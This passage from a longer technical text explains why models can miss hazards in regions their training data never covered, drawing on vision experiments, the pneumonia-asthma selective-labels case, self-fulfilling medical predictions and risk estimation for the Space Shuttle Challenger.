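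With global average pooling added, VGG16 reached 98 per cent accuracy at new places without any pretraining. ResNet-50 includes this kind of pooling as standard but did badly. Its accuracy formed a checkerboard pattern across the canvas. Researchers usually attribute this pattern to layers that move their filters several pixels at a time, because the response to an object can then depend on how it lines up with those steps.

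ImageNet training had probably helped because it used random crops, which show the same object in different parts of the frame. To check, Biscione and Bowers replaced the photographs with simple images scattered over the whole canvas. A VGG16 network learned letters in all positions, then digits in a single position, and recognised the digits elsewhere 96.8 per cent of the time. Pretraining on a set of only ten images, however, gave poor results when the network then learned anything more varied.

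Training across the whole canvas was also not enough when each letter hardly moved. The researchers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed two letters in each. The network then recognised each letter only in its own area, and when it later learned digits at one location, it did not generalise to other locations.

### An empty quadrant and a quadrant of other letters

Biscione and Bowers next gave the upper-right quarter of the canvas special treatment, again with VGG16 and the handwritten letters.

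| Letters shown in the upper-right quadrant | Letters shown in the rest of the canvas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | A to Z | partial recognition in the empty quadrant |
| T to Z | A to S | A to S recognised only outside the quadrant |
| A to Z | only A, A to J, A to T or A to Y | the other letters never recognised outside the quadrant |

When the quadrant was empty in training, the network recognised E and Z there perfectly and several other letters almost perfectly, but had only partial success with most letters. When the quadrant held other letters in training, this transfer disappeared. Similarly, in the text and face experiments described earlier, harmless examples from a region hurt performance more than having no examples from it.

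The bottom row is the closest match to a hazard detector. The letters shown everywhere can stand for ordinary objects, and those confined to the quadrant for hazards. The quadrant is then the familiar region and the rest of the canvas is the always-safe region. Hazards there are the empty cell, since training never showed them. The small linear classifier learned the general rule in this setup, but VGG16 did not. Even when 25 letters appeared everywhere and only Z was confined to the quadrant, VGG16 never recognised Z outside it.

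This looks odd beside the 96.8 per cent for digits, where the network had also seen many classes everywhere and others in only one place. But the order of training differed. The network trained on all the letters together, so every image from outside the quadrant had a label other than Z and pushed the network away from answering "Z" there. It trained on the digits later and alone, so no image in that stage showed anything else in the places where the digits were missing. This explanation fits the results, but Biscione and Bowers did not test it.

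Real regions with few or no recorded hazards are seldom empty. A quiet street has parked cars, trees and people on the pavement, all correctly labelled harmless, so the poor results in the lower two rows are a better guide to hazard detection than the partial success in the top row. Unlike most hazards, though, the letters appeared on a plain black background. The network also had to choose among 26 labels, whereas a detector that only has to separate danger from safety can learn what many hazards have in common.

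### What narrow fine-tuning takes away

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing network further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Biscione and Bowers found that it could damage a network's learned ability to recognise objects wherever they appear. Networks trained on rendered objects all over the canvas classified at least 95 per cent of them correctly. After further training on the same set of objects at a single location, their accuracy across the whole canvas fell to 79.56 per cent. Biscione and Bowers believe that fine-tuning had taught the networks to ignore the areas where nothing appeared.

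To see whether the networks had ever been invariant, they compared the internal responses to an object and to a shifted copy. Let T be the average similarity between the two, and U the average similarity between different objects. Their score is

I = (T − U) / (1 − U)

For example, if T = 0.9 and U = 0.4, I is about 0.83. Subtracting U matters because otherwise a network that responded the same way to everything would seem perfectly invariant. Untrained networks nearly always scored below 0.2. After training on images scattered over the canvas, they averaged 0.83 on image sets not used in training. Fine-tuning at one location then lowered the score. Biscione and Bowers attribute the loss to *catastrophic interference*, in which new training overwrites weights that an earlier skill depended on. They suggest combining fine-tuning with methods that protect old skills, but did not try this.

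Engineers often build detectors this way, fine-tuning a broadly trained network on records from the place where the detector will work. If those records contain no hazards in some region, fine-tuning can remove an ability the network had at the start.

Object detectors for ordinary photographs show milder versions of the same weakness. During training, a detector normally learns to match several candidate positions, called positive samples, to each object. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023) left all the objects in the training images but kept only one positive sample for each object in the left half. The detector became worse at finding objects in that half, and the gap narrowed when the researchers allowed more samples there. *Zone Evaluation* (2023) tested ten popular detectors on five data sets and found that they performed unevenly across the image and worse near the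 borders. Scores for the outer 96 per cent of the picture were lower than the score for the whole picture, so a small area in the centre was raising the average.

### Animals at new camera sites

Moving a letter across a black canvas changes only its position, but photographing an animal at a new site also changes the background, lighting and viewing angle. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied this with camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement, at 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained networks on images from ten sites and compared results there with results at nine sites not used for training.

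| Task | Sites used in training | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| naming the animal, whole image (error) | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| naming the animal, image cropped to the animal (error) | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| finding the animal (mean average precision) | about 77% | about 71% |

Mean average precision, or mAP, is close to the AUPRC averaged over categories, so higher is better. The network that classified the animals had been pretrained on ImageNet, with random crops, and its error still doubled at new sites. Cropping away most of the background lowered the error everywhere, but the error at new sites was still more than twice that at familiar sites, so the background explains only part of the gap. Some of the mistakes the researchers examined involved unusual poses or animals that looked much like another species.

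Finding animals transferred to new sites much better than identifying them. When the researchers used the most confident detection from each burst of up to five pictures, the scores at old and new sites were almost equal, at around 85 per cent. That is encouraging for hazard detection, where noticing that something is there may be enough to justify slowing down. But to find 95 per cent of the animals, the detectors needed a confidence threshold so low that only 1 per cent of their detections were correct.

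More pictures from the same sites did not close the accuracy gap between familiar and new sites. When the network was trained on all the images from each training site instead of a quarter of them, its accuracy on cropped images of animals at new sites rose from 80.6 to 83.4 per cent. The researchers estimated that the network needed about 10,000 training examples of a species to reach the same error rate at new sites that it reached with 500 at familiar ones.

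These sites were absent from the training images, so they correspond to the empty quadrant. Beery and colleagues did not test the harder case of a camera that had recorded thousands of harmless pictures before a dangerous animal walked past.

### Skis without a skier

An object's surroundings can also act as a region. Beery and colleagues illustrated this with a commercial recognition service. It correctly labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture, but for a picture of cows on a beach it returned only labels such as "water" and "seashore".

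Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, measured the effect on a large collection of everyday photographs. Skis appeared with a person in 2,209 of the training images and without one in 29. For the 20 categories that depended most on a companion object, a standard classifier scored a mean average precision of 66.2 per cent when the companion was present and 24.5 per cent when it was absent. Part of that gap may arise because the pictures without the companion are harder to classify. Skateboards photographed alone, for example, appear from more varied angles than skateboards under a rider.

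The researchers compared several remedies. Giving ten times the weight to the rare images without the companion raised their score to 30.4 per cent, but lowered the score on the usual images to 60.8. Deleting the usual images from training was worse because it cut the score on them to 28.7. The researchers' own method reserved half of the classifier's internal features for learning from the rare images and let the other half learn only from the usual ones. It scored 28.8 per cent on the rare images and 66.0 on the usual ones. The method barely lowered the score on the usual images, but more than half of the gap between the two scores remained.

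All these methods need some examples of the rare combination. There were only 29 pictures of unattended skis, but a hazard detector has no examples to reweight for regions where its training images never showed a hazard.

Removing context altogether can also be dangerous. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car braking in the next lane. On an open road the driver may only be preparing to turn, but at a pedestrian crossing the braking may be the only visible sign of someone stepping out. In the paper's method, one model, trained on human annotations of a small part of the data, predicts which features matter in the present context, and a second model makes the decision from those features alone. This improved results by about 5 per cent on recorded traffic from Waymo's cars. The method depends on annotators who know when the context matters,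 and they may themselves assume that a region is safe.

### Position in vision transformers

Since about 2020, many image systems have used *vision transformers* in place of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and lets every patch draw on information from every other. It would have no record of where the patches came from, so designers normally add a *position embedding*, a further list of numbers for each place in the grid:

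input for patch i = (content of patch i) + P_i

The network usually learns the values of P from its training data. A vision transformer receives position directly, whereas a convolutional network has to infer it from the image borders. The transformer can learn that a region is safe if that helps it fit the training examples.

Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, estimated how much a network's output depends on position by shuffling the position embeddings and comparing the effect on the output with that of the picture's content. Networks relied on position more when position was more useful for the task. Removing the position embeddings improved accuracy on satellite images, where a river or road can lie anywhere, but made it much worse on photographs of house numbers, where the task is to read only the middle digit.

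Networks pretrained on ImageNet relied on position about as much as networks trained on a small subset of the same photographs. This need not contradict the letter experiments, in which ImageNet helped so much, because Bruintjes and van Gemert did not test objects at places where training had never shown them. Position is a useful clue in ImageNet because photographers tend to centre their subject, but a network may use that clue and still recognise an object in a corner.

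They also proposed letting the network learn how much to rely on position, by multiplying all the position embeddings by one learned number. With the standard type of embedding, this raised accuracy on the satellite images from 90.7 to 91.8 per cent. It would probably not help with an empty cell. If all the hazards in the training data lie in one region, relying on position improves the training score, so training would not reduce that reliance.

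The training method can also make a transformer's processing more local. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained a small vision transformer with and without CutMix, which replaces a rectangle in one training image with a piece of another, so the network has to recognise objects from fragments. They then measured the average distance over which each attention head, a component that moves information between patches, gathers its information, as a fraction of the image's diagonal.

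On a set of small images in 100 categories, the most local head had a distance of 0.316 under basic training. Adding CutMix alone reduced it to 0.021, and a fuller set of modern techniques including CutMix reduced it to 0.008. Every version without CutMix stayed at 0.210 or above. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network works locally. Another technique, which alters the colours and geometry of whole images, raised accuracy as much as CutMix did (from 48.5 per cent to about 55) but left the most local head at 0.254.

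The evidence is thin because the researchers trained one small design once per setting, and the full set of techniques had a much weaker effect on two other image datasets. They also did not test whether the network recognised objects in new places. It might not, because a head that looks only at nearby patches still receives their position embeddings and could apply a different rule in each part of the picture.

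### Predicting when a detector will miss someone

If the detector cannot be made reliable everywhere, a second system might recognise when it is likely to fail. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built such a system to monitor YOLOv8, a common object detector. They ran YOLOv8 on about 64,000 photographs containing people and labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a network trained on unlabelled images. They trained the monitor so that the two sets of features are similar for safe photographs and differ for unsafe ones.

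YOLOv8 alone found 64.3 per cent of the people in the test photographs. With the monitor's threshold set for a false positive rate of 5 per cent, YOLOv8 found 84.5 per cent of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. The monitor does not find the people in the photographs it rejects, so the benefit depends on whether the system can respond safely to those photographs, such as by slowing down or asking a human.

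Three monitors fitted only to the safe photographs (normal-only training) reached 65.1 to 65.5 per cent, barely better than no monitor. They flagged unusual pictures, but YOLOv8 often misses people in ordinary ones. Similarly, a picture from the always-safe region of a hazard detector may look familiar in almost every respect except the hazard.

The gain was smaller on new kinds of picture. On cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather, the average share of people found rose from 29.1 per cent without the monitor to 34.2 per cent with it. The paper's conclusion gives 85 per cent for both familiar and new kinds of picture, but its results do not support that figure for the new ones. The monitor learned from the detector's recorded misses, so it may also lack examples wherever the training photographs contained no misses.

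### Architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning

For VGG16, changing the architecture had the largest effect. Global average pooling raised its accuracy at new places from near chance to 98 per cent, more than ImageNet pretraining did. But the same pooling failed in ResNet-50, and border effects can still give a network information about position, so a designer cannot rely on the architecture without testing the trained network. Local filters make it possible to learn one rule for the whole picture, but later layers can still learn a separate rule for each place.

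Varied pretraining can teach a model to recognise objects anywhere in the image even when its architecture does not ensure this, provided that the objects appear in different positions during pretraining. It worked best when only position changed, and a large performance gap remained when the camera site changed too. Later fine-tuning can undo the benefit, especially if the fine-tuning images show the safe region full of harmless things and never with a hazard. If there are no real hazards from that region to add to the fine-tuning data, engineers can shift or paste in hazards from elsewhere, though a pasted pedestrian will not reproduce the lighting or behaviour of a real one.

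Biscione and Bowers moved each test image over a 19-by-19 grid of points and plotted the accuracy at each point. Making the same map for a hazard detector before and after fine-tuning would be an easy way to check whether fine-tuning had created a blind spot.

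## Pneumonia patients with asthma, whose treatment hid their risk

A model can also miss a hazard that appeared often in its training data, if an intervention usually prevented the harm. In the 1990s, researchers trained models on American hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the models learned to associate asthma with a lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

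### The hospital records

The project aimed to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. About 11 per cent of the patients died in hospital. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

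The researchers compared eight methods, including logistic regression, a neural network, a nearest-neighbour method and a program that learned if-then rules. They used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of those had died. When they selected about 30 per cent of the patients, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those selected had died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other whether the researchers selected 10 per cent of patients, 60 per cent or any share between.

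All of these patients were in hospital. To apply the results to home treatment, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption openly, but it fails for any group that survives because of hospital care.

### How the asthma rule came to light

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule-learning program, whose output doctors could read. One of its rules predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. Caruana and colleagues report that another rule predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for the general population.

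The neural networks were the most accurate models, and the team had considered them for a clinical trial. But the team reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too. It knew ways to remove that pattern, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but rejected the networks because nobody could inspect them for similar mistakes. For example, they might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment. The team instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that a person could change.

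This choice lowered AUROC by about 0.02 on these records. The difference looked larger on a second data set, where Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) measured 0.863 for a neural network and 0.774 for logistic regression in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. But logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half as much training data, so part of that gap may come from how the researchers selected its variables.

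There is less evidence for this explanation than the story's fame suggests. Neither of the 1990s papers reports the asthma rule, and Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how much it helped them. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma when they were only mildly ill. These patients would then have died less often even if intensive care had made no difference. Under either explanation, the low death rate results from doctors' decisions, so it is a poor reason to send such patients home.

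### An invented hospital

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, all in intensive care, and 9,000 without asthma, all in ordinary care.

| | Ordinary care | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% would die (no records) | 5% die |
| No asthma | 10% die | no records |

The records contain 50 deaths among the patients with asthma and 900 among the others. A model that fits the records perfectly predicts a 5 per cent risk of death with asthma and 10 per cent without. Asthma therefore appears to halve the risk, although it would double the risk if everyone had ordinary care. Logistic regression models the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. It gives asthma a weight of −0.75, but the correct weight under ordinary care is +0.81.

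The hospital now uses the model to give its 1,000 intensive-care places to the patients with the highest predicted risk. All the places go to patients without asthma, and deaths among the asthma patients rise from 50 to 200. If intensive care also cuts the other patients' risk by three quarters, it saves 75 of the 1,000 who receive it, but total deaths still rise from 950 to 1,025.

Retraining would not permanently fix the problem. In the new records, 20 per cent of the asthma patients died, so the next model would rate them as high-risk and they would return to intensive care. Their death rate would then fall to 5 per cent, and the model trained on those records would again rate them as low-risk.

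### Selective labels

Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. The data show what happened under the decision someone made, but not what would have happened under the alternative. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes. In the pneumonia study, the models estimated a patient's risk of death given the care such patients usually received, but the doctors needed to know the risk if they sent the patient home.

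*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes outcomes that are missing because of a decision from outcomes that the decision changed, and uses the term "selective labels" only for the first kind. The asthma case is the second kind, as are security logs that look harmless because controls blocked the attacks. The second kind is harder to notice because no outcomes are missing. A bank has no outcome for a loan it refused, but every pneumonia patient has an accurate outcome on record.

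In the invented hospital, no patients with asthma received ordinary care. The models in the real study could not detect this kind of gap because the 46 findings did not include treatment. Asthma therefore appeared to lower a patient's risk, although it is a hazard.

### Why more records and better accuracy do not help

Ten times as many records from the invented hospital would only make the 5 per cent estimate more precise. In the real study, the neural network's error hardly fell beyond about 3,000 training cases, and Cooper and colleagues concluded that more data of the same kind was unlikely to help.

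Test accuracy is misleading here because the test patients had received the same protective treatment. A model that correctly estimated the asthma patients' untreated risk of death at 20 per cent would look badly wrong on a test set in which 5 per cent of them died.

Testing at other hospitals has the same weakness if doctors there treat asthma the same way. In *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) derived a severity score from 14,199 inpatients. The score also predicted deaths well in a second data set from different hospitals. This is good evidence that the score works under customary care, but little evidence of what would happen if doctors changed that care.

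Smoothing over similar patients can't recover the hidden risk either. The nearest-neighbour method in the 1997 study estimated a patient's risk as the share of deaths among the 400 most similar patients. In the invented hospital, those neighbours would have death rates between 5 and 10 per cent, so averaging them could not give the hidden risk of 20 per cent. Local-feature bias would not help, because it would apply the same mistaken asthma rule to everyone.

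### Editing a readable model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a *generalized additive model*, which adds up a separate contribution from each finding:

log-odds of death = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can inspect. A second version added terms for ten pairs of findings.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
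| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The readable models were at least as accurate as the others on this task. The version with pairwise terms also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, and an expert could delete that term or redraw its graph. The model linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk as well. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

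The original team had not noticed those two patterns, even though the rules and weights were readable. Experts catch only the errors that look wrong to them, and they must then know how to correct them. In the invented hospital, setting the asthma weight to zero would raise the predicted risk to 10 per cent, still only half the true risk. Deleting the asthma variable and retraining could be worse, because the model may shift some of the mistaken reduction in risk to a related finding such as wheezing.

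### Recording the treatment

A model can instead take the treatment as an input, so that doctors can see the predicted risk under ordinary care. This works if enough patients with asthma received ordinary care. In the invented hospital none did, so asthma and intensive care always occur together, like the feature and the region in one version of the linear classifier. A logistic regression fitted to keep its weights small would split the apparent benefit equally between the two, and would predict a risk of about 7 per cent for an asthma patient under ordinary care.

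The second data set included patients treated at home, but the researchers still had to assume some outcomes. The neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients. Five of them (1.3 per cent) had died or suffered another dire outcome, compared with five of the 280 (1.8 per cent) whom doctors had treated at home. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the researchers assumed that they would have done equally well at home. Partly for this reason, they called the analysis preliminary.

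Their definition of a dire outcome partly addressed this problem by including admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock, even if the patient survived. Of the 79 test patients who had a dire outcome, 27 had only this kind. A model trained on this definition can learn that rescued patients were in danger, though it would still miss those whom doctors sent to intensive care as a precaution.

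### Estimating the untreated risk

Causal methods try to estimate what would have happened under a different decision. Suppose the invented hospital had given ordinary care to 100 of its 1,000 asthma patients, and 20 of them died. If doctors had in effect chosen the 100 at random, 20 per cent would be a fair estimate of the risk under ordinary care for the whole group. If they had chosen the patients who looked strongest, based on signs they did not record, the estimate would be too low. If we assume nothing about how they chose, the risk for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if none of the other 900 would have died under ordinary care, to 92 per cent, if all of them would.

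*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a general analysis of such data. It obtains only a range of possible answers when the decision-makers may have used unrecorded information. Exact answers require that the recorded information account for the decision-makers' choices and that every kind of case had some chance of being observed.

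Differences between doctors can supply some of the missing evidence, because a patient whom one doctor sends to intensive care might have stayed on an ordinary ward under another. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such disagreements to learn about unseen outcomes. This doesn't work where all the doctors agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such agreement is common because the experts are also trying to predict the outcome, so some cases may never receive the other decision.

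If a drug lowers a patient's blood pressure, a model may count the benefit twice at the next visit, once for the drug and once for the lower reading. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied several models to the records of 4 million British patients and found that one gave inconsistent risks over time. Holding readings such as blood pressure at their untreated level removed the inconsistency without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk.

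### Trials

Randomly assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital would directly provide the missing data. Cooper and colleagues ruled this out in 1997 as unethical, because some severely ill patients would have to go home. They proposed randomising the doctors instead, so that some could consult the model and others could not. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

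*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also recommends randomising units, hospitals or teams, but warns that such a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. An average result could hide harm to a small group, so the trial would have to report results for patients with asthma separately.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops a less demanding design that uses the predicted-risk threshold above which patients receive treatment. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike except for the treatment, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the treatment. The comparison provides little evidence about patients far below the threshold, where a mistaken asthma rule could put patients with asthma.

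### Accurate models that do harm

A hospital might skip the trial and instead monitor the model's accuracy once doctors start using it. This would work in the invented hospital, where the AUROC of a model that uses only asthma would fall from 0.53 to 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

But a model's accuracy can also rise when its use harms patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, then restricts it to those a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they go untreated, even though these tumours respond best to radiotherapy. They die sooner as a result, which widens the survival gap between them and the other patients and raises the model's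 AUROC.

The researchers prove this for a whole class of cases. They assume that a model divides patients by one yes-or-no feature, and that previously either everyone or no one received the treatment. If the treatment never makes patients worse off and the hospital now reserves it for those with the best prognosis, the AUROC cannot fall.

*Calibration*, the match between predicted and actual rates, is no more reliable. In the same setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment had no effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that American and European regulators still plan to monitor medical AI mostly by its predictive performance.

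Retraining can reinforce the error. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital offers a machine that oxygenates the blood only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance, so these patients go without it and die. Retrained on these deaths, the model then puts such patients' chance at zero.

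A helpful model can also distort its own training data. If it warns of septic shock and doctors prevent the shock, the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. Retraining on those records could teach it that the warning signs are harmless, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was harmless. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That could help where doctors sometimes ignored the prediction, but in the invented hospital it would give less weight to the outcome of every patient with asthma.

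## The Space Shuttle before Challenger, and how to estimate a risk never yet seen

The pneumonia researchers had more than a thousand deaths to learn from, but NASA had not lost a vehicle or crew in the Space Shuttle's first 24 flights. On the 25th, on 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart soon after launch because a joint in one of its booster rockets leaked hot gas. All seven people on board were killed.

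In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

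### What 24 successes can support

If every flight has the same probability p of ending in a loss, and the flights are independent, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24.

| Assumed loss rate | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 78.6% |
| 1 in 25 | 37.5% |

The record fits management's figure better than the engineers', but only by a factor of 1.27, so anyone who had good reason to believe the engineers beforehand had almost as much reason afterwards.

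To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, statisticians often look for the p at which so clean a record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

This 95 per cent upper bound is about 12 per cent, or one loss in every eight or nine flights. Taking logarithms gives a shortcut, the *rule of three*, which puts the bound after n safe trials at about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for n above 30. With 24 flights it gives 12.5 per cent, which is slightly too high. By the same reasoning, Tempe's ten injury-free years are consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.3 injuries a year. NASA would have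 needed some 300,000 flights without a loss to bring the Shuttle's bound down to 1 in 100,000.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess rather than an upper bound. It starts by treating all values of p as equally likely. After k losses in n flights, it estimates the chance of a loss on the next flight as (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no losses in 24 flights, the estimate is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent.

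Laplace's rule starts from a seemingly neutral assumption. Another common "neutral" starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.5/25, or 2 per cent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to such starting points because they can conflict, and recommend using what is known about the event. They also warn that an upper bound chosen for caution can be counterproductive in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives one reason, which is that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. If two parts of the Shuttle had each survived 24 flights, combining their separate bounds would put the risk of either failing at up to 22 per cent, but treating the same flights as one record of both parts gives a bound of 12 per cent.

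### Damage to the O-rings

NASA had more evidence about the risk than the number of safe returns. Each booster was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. After some flights, engineers found that hot gas had eaten into a ring (erosion) or leaked past it (blow-by), neither of which the designers had expected.

Officials often treated these near misses as evidence of safety because the Shuttle had survived them, when they were in fact evidence of danger. When gas eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. A bridge that cracks under its expected load has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. He also compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot gives little reason to feel safe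 about the next.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had accepted increasing risk in this way. In 1985 a project manager placed a formal constraint on launches because of erosion in one type of joint, then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's.

The forecast for that launch put the joints at 31°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, initially advised in writing against launching below 53°F, and they continued to object after their management reversed the advice. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that the people who made the final decision didn't know about the written advice or the engineers' continued objections.

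The effect of cold was a subject of discussion on the night before the launch, in a three-hour teleconference with which Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, begin their study. Managers compared the temperatures of the flights with O-ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. They left out the flights without damage. The commission put them back:

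| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The managers needed to know how often cold flights were damaged. They could not learn this from the seven damaged flights alone, which showed only how much of the damage had occurred in cold weather. They also had to count the cold flights without damage, and there were none. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence that temperature mattered, because the cutoff between cold and warm flights was chosen after looking at the data.

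The table also makes warm weather look slightly safer than the evidence supports. Its total of 20 appears to count one flight, at 80°F, as undamaged, although its boosters were lost at sea and nobody inspected their joints.

### A probability for a failure that had never happened

Near misses let analysts split a disaster that has never happened into steps, most of which have occurred before. After the Challenger accident, the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* did this for one route to failure at 31°F.

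| Step in a single joint | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| gas erodes the primary ring | 0.95 | trend from warmer flights |
| gas gets past the eroded ring | 0.292 | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
| gas erodes the secondary ring | 0.286 | 2 of 7 cases |
| the secondary ring fails | unknown | never seen |

The first number comes from a logistic regression in which the log-odds of erosion are about 8.3 − 0.17t, where t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. At 70°F this gives a probability of erosion under 3 per cent.

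The last number, the chance that an eroded secondary ring fails, has to come from engineering judgement. If it is a quarter, the chance of failure in one joint is 0.95 × 0.292 × 0.286 × 0.25, or about 2 per cent, and the chance across the six joints of this type is about 11 per cent. Statistical uncertainty gives a 90 per cent interval from 1 to 12 per cent, which is wide mostly because 31°F lies far outside the data. The National Academies committee offered the calculation only as an illustration, and it knew by then which part had failed. Even so, the bottom of the interval is a thousand times management's figure.

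### Hazard priors

An analyst can also build background knowledge into the estimate from the start, by stating a hazard prior for the region. The *Beta distribution* is a convenient way to do so. Beta(a, b) acts like an earlier record containing a hazards and b safe inputs, with a mean of a/(a + b). After k hazards in n new inputs, the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with a mean of

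(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case Beta(1, 1).

Two priors with the same mean can respond very differently to a quiet period.

| | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at the start | 1% | 1% |
| After 1,000 safe inputs | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| After 1,000 safe inputs, then one hazard | 0.18% | 0.10% |

Beta(1, 99) represents a fairly firm belief that around 1 per cent of inputs are hazardous. Beta(0.01, 0.99) represents a suspicion that the region is either almost perfectly safe or quite dangerous. It gives an 87 per cent chance that the true rate is below one in a million, and its mean is 1 per cent only because of the small chance that the rate is much higher. A thousand safe inputs nearly rule out the dangerous alternative, but if a hazard then appears, the estimated rate rises a hundredfold.

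An analyst who reports only "a prior of 1 per cent" has therefore left out the total a + b, which measures how much past experience the prior is worth. This total matters most in a region with no recorded hazards, because it determines how quickly the estimated risk falls as observations without a hazard accumulate.

### Borrowing a rate from other regions

Other regions can supply the prior. For the Shuttle's boosters, the obvious source was other solid-fuel rockets. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might get the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two boosters, which doubles the risk. If we take 1 in 50 for each booster, the combined risk is 1 in 25, which we can express as a Beta(1, 24) prior. Updating on 24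 safe flights lowers the estimate to 1 in 49.

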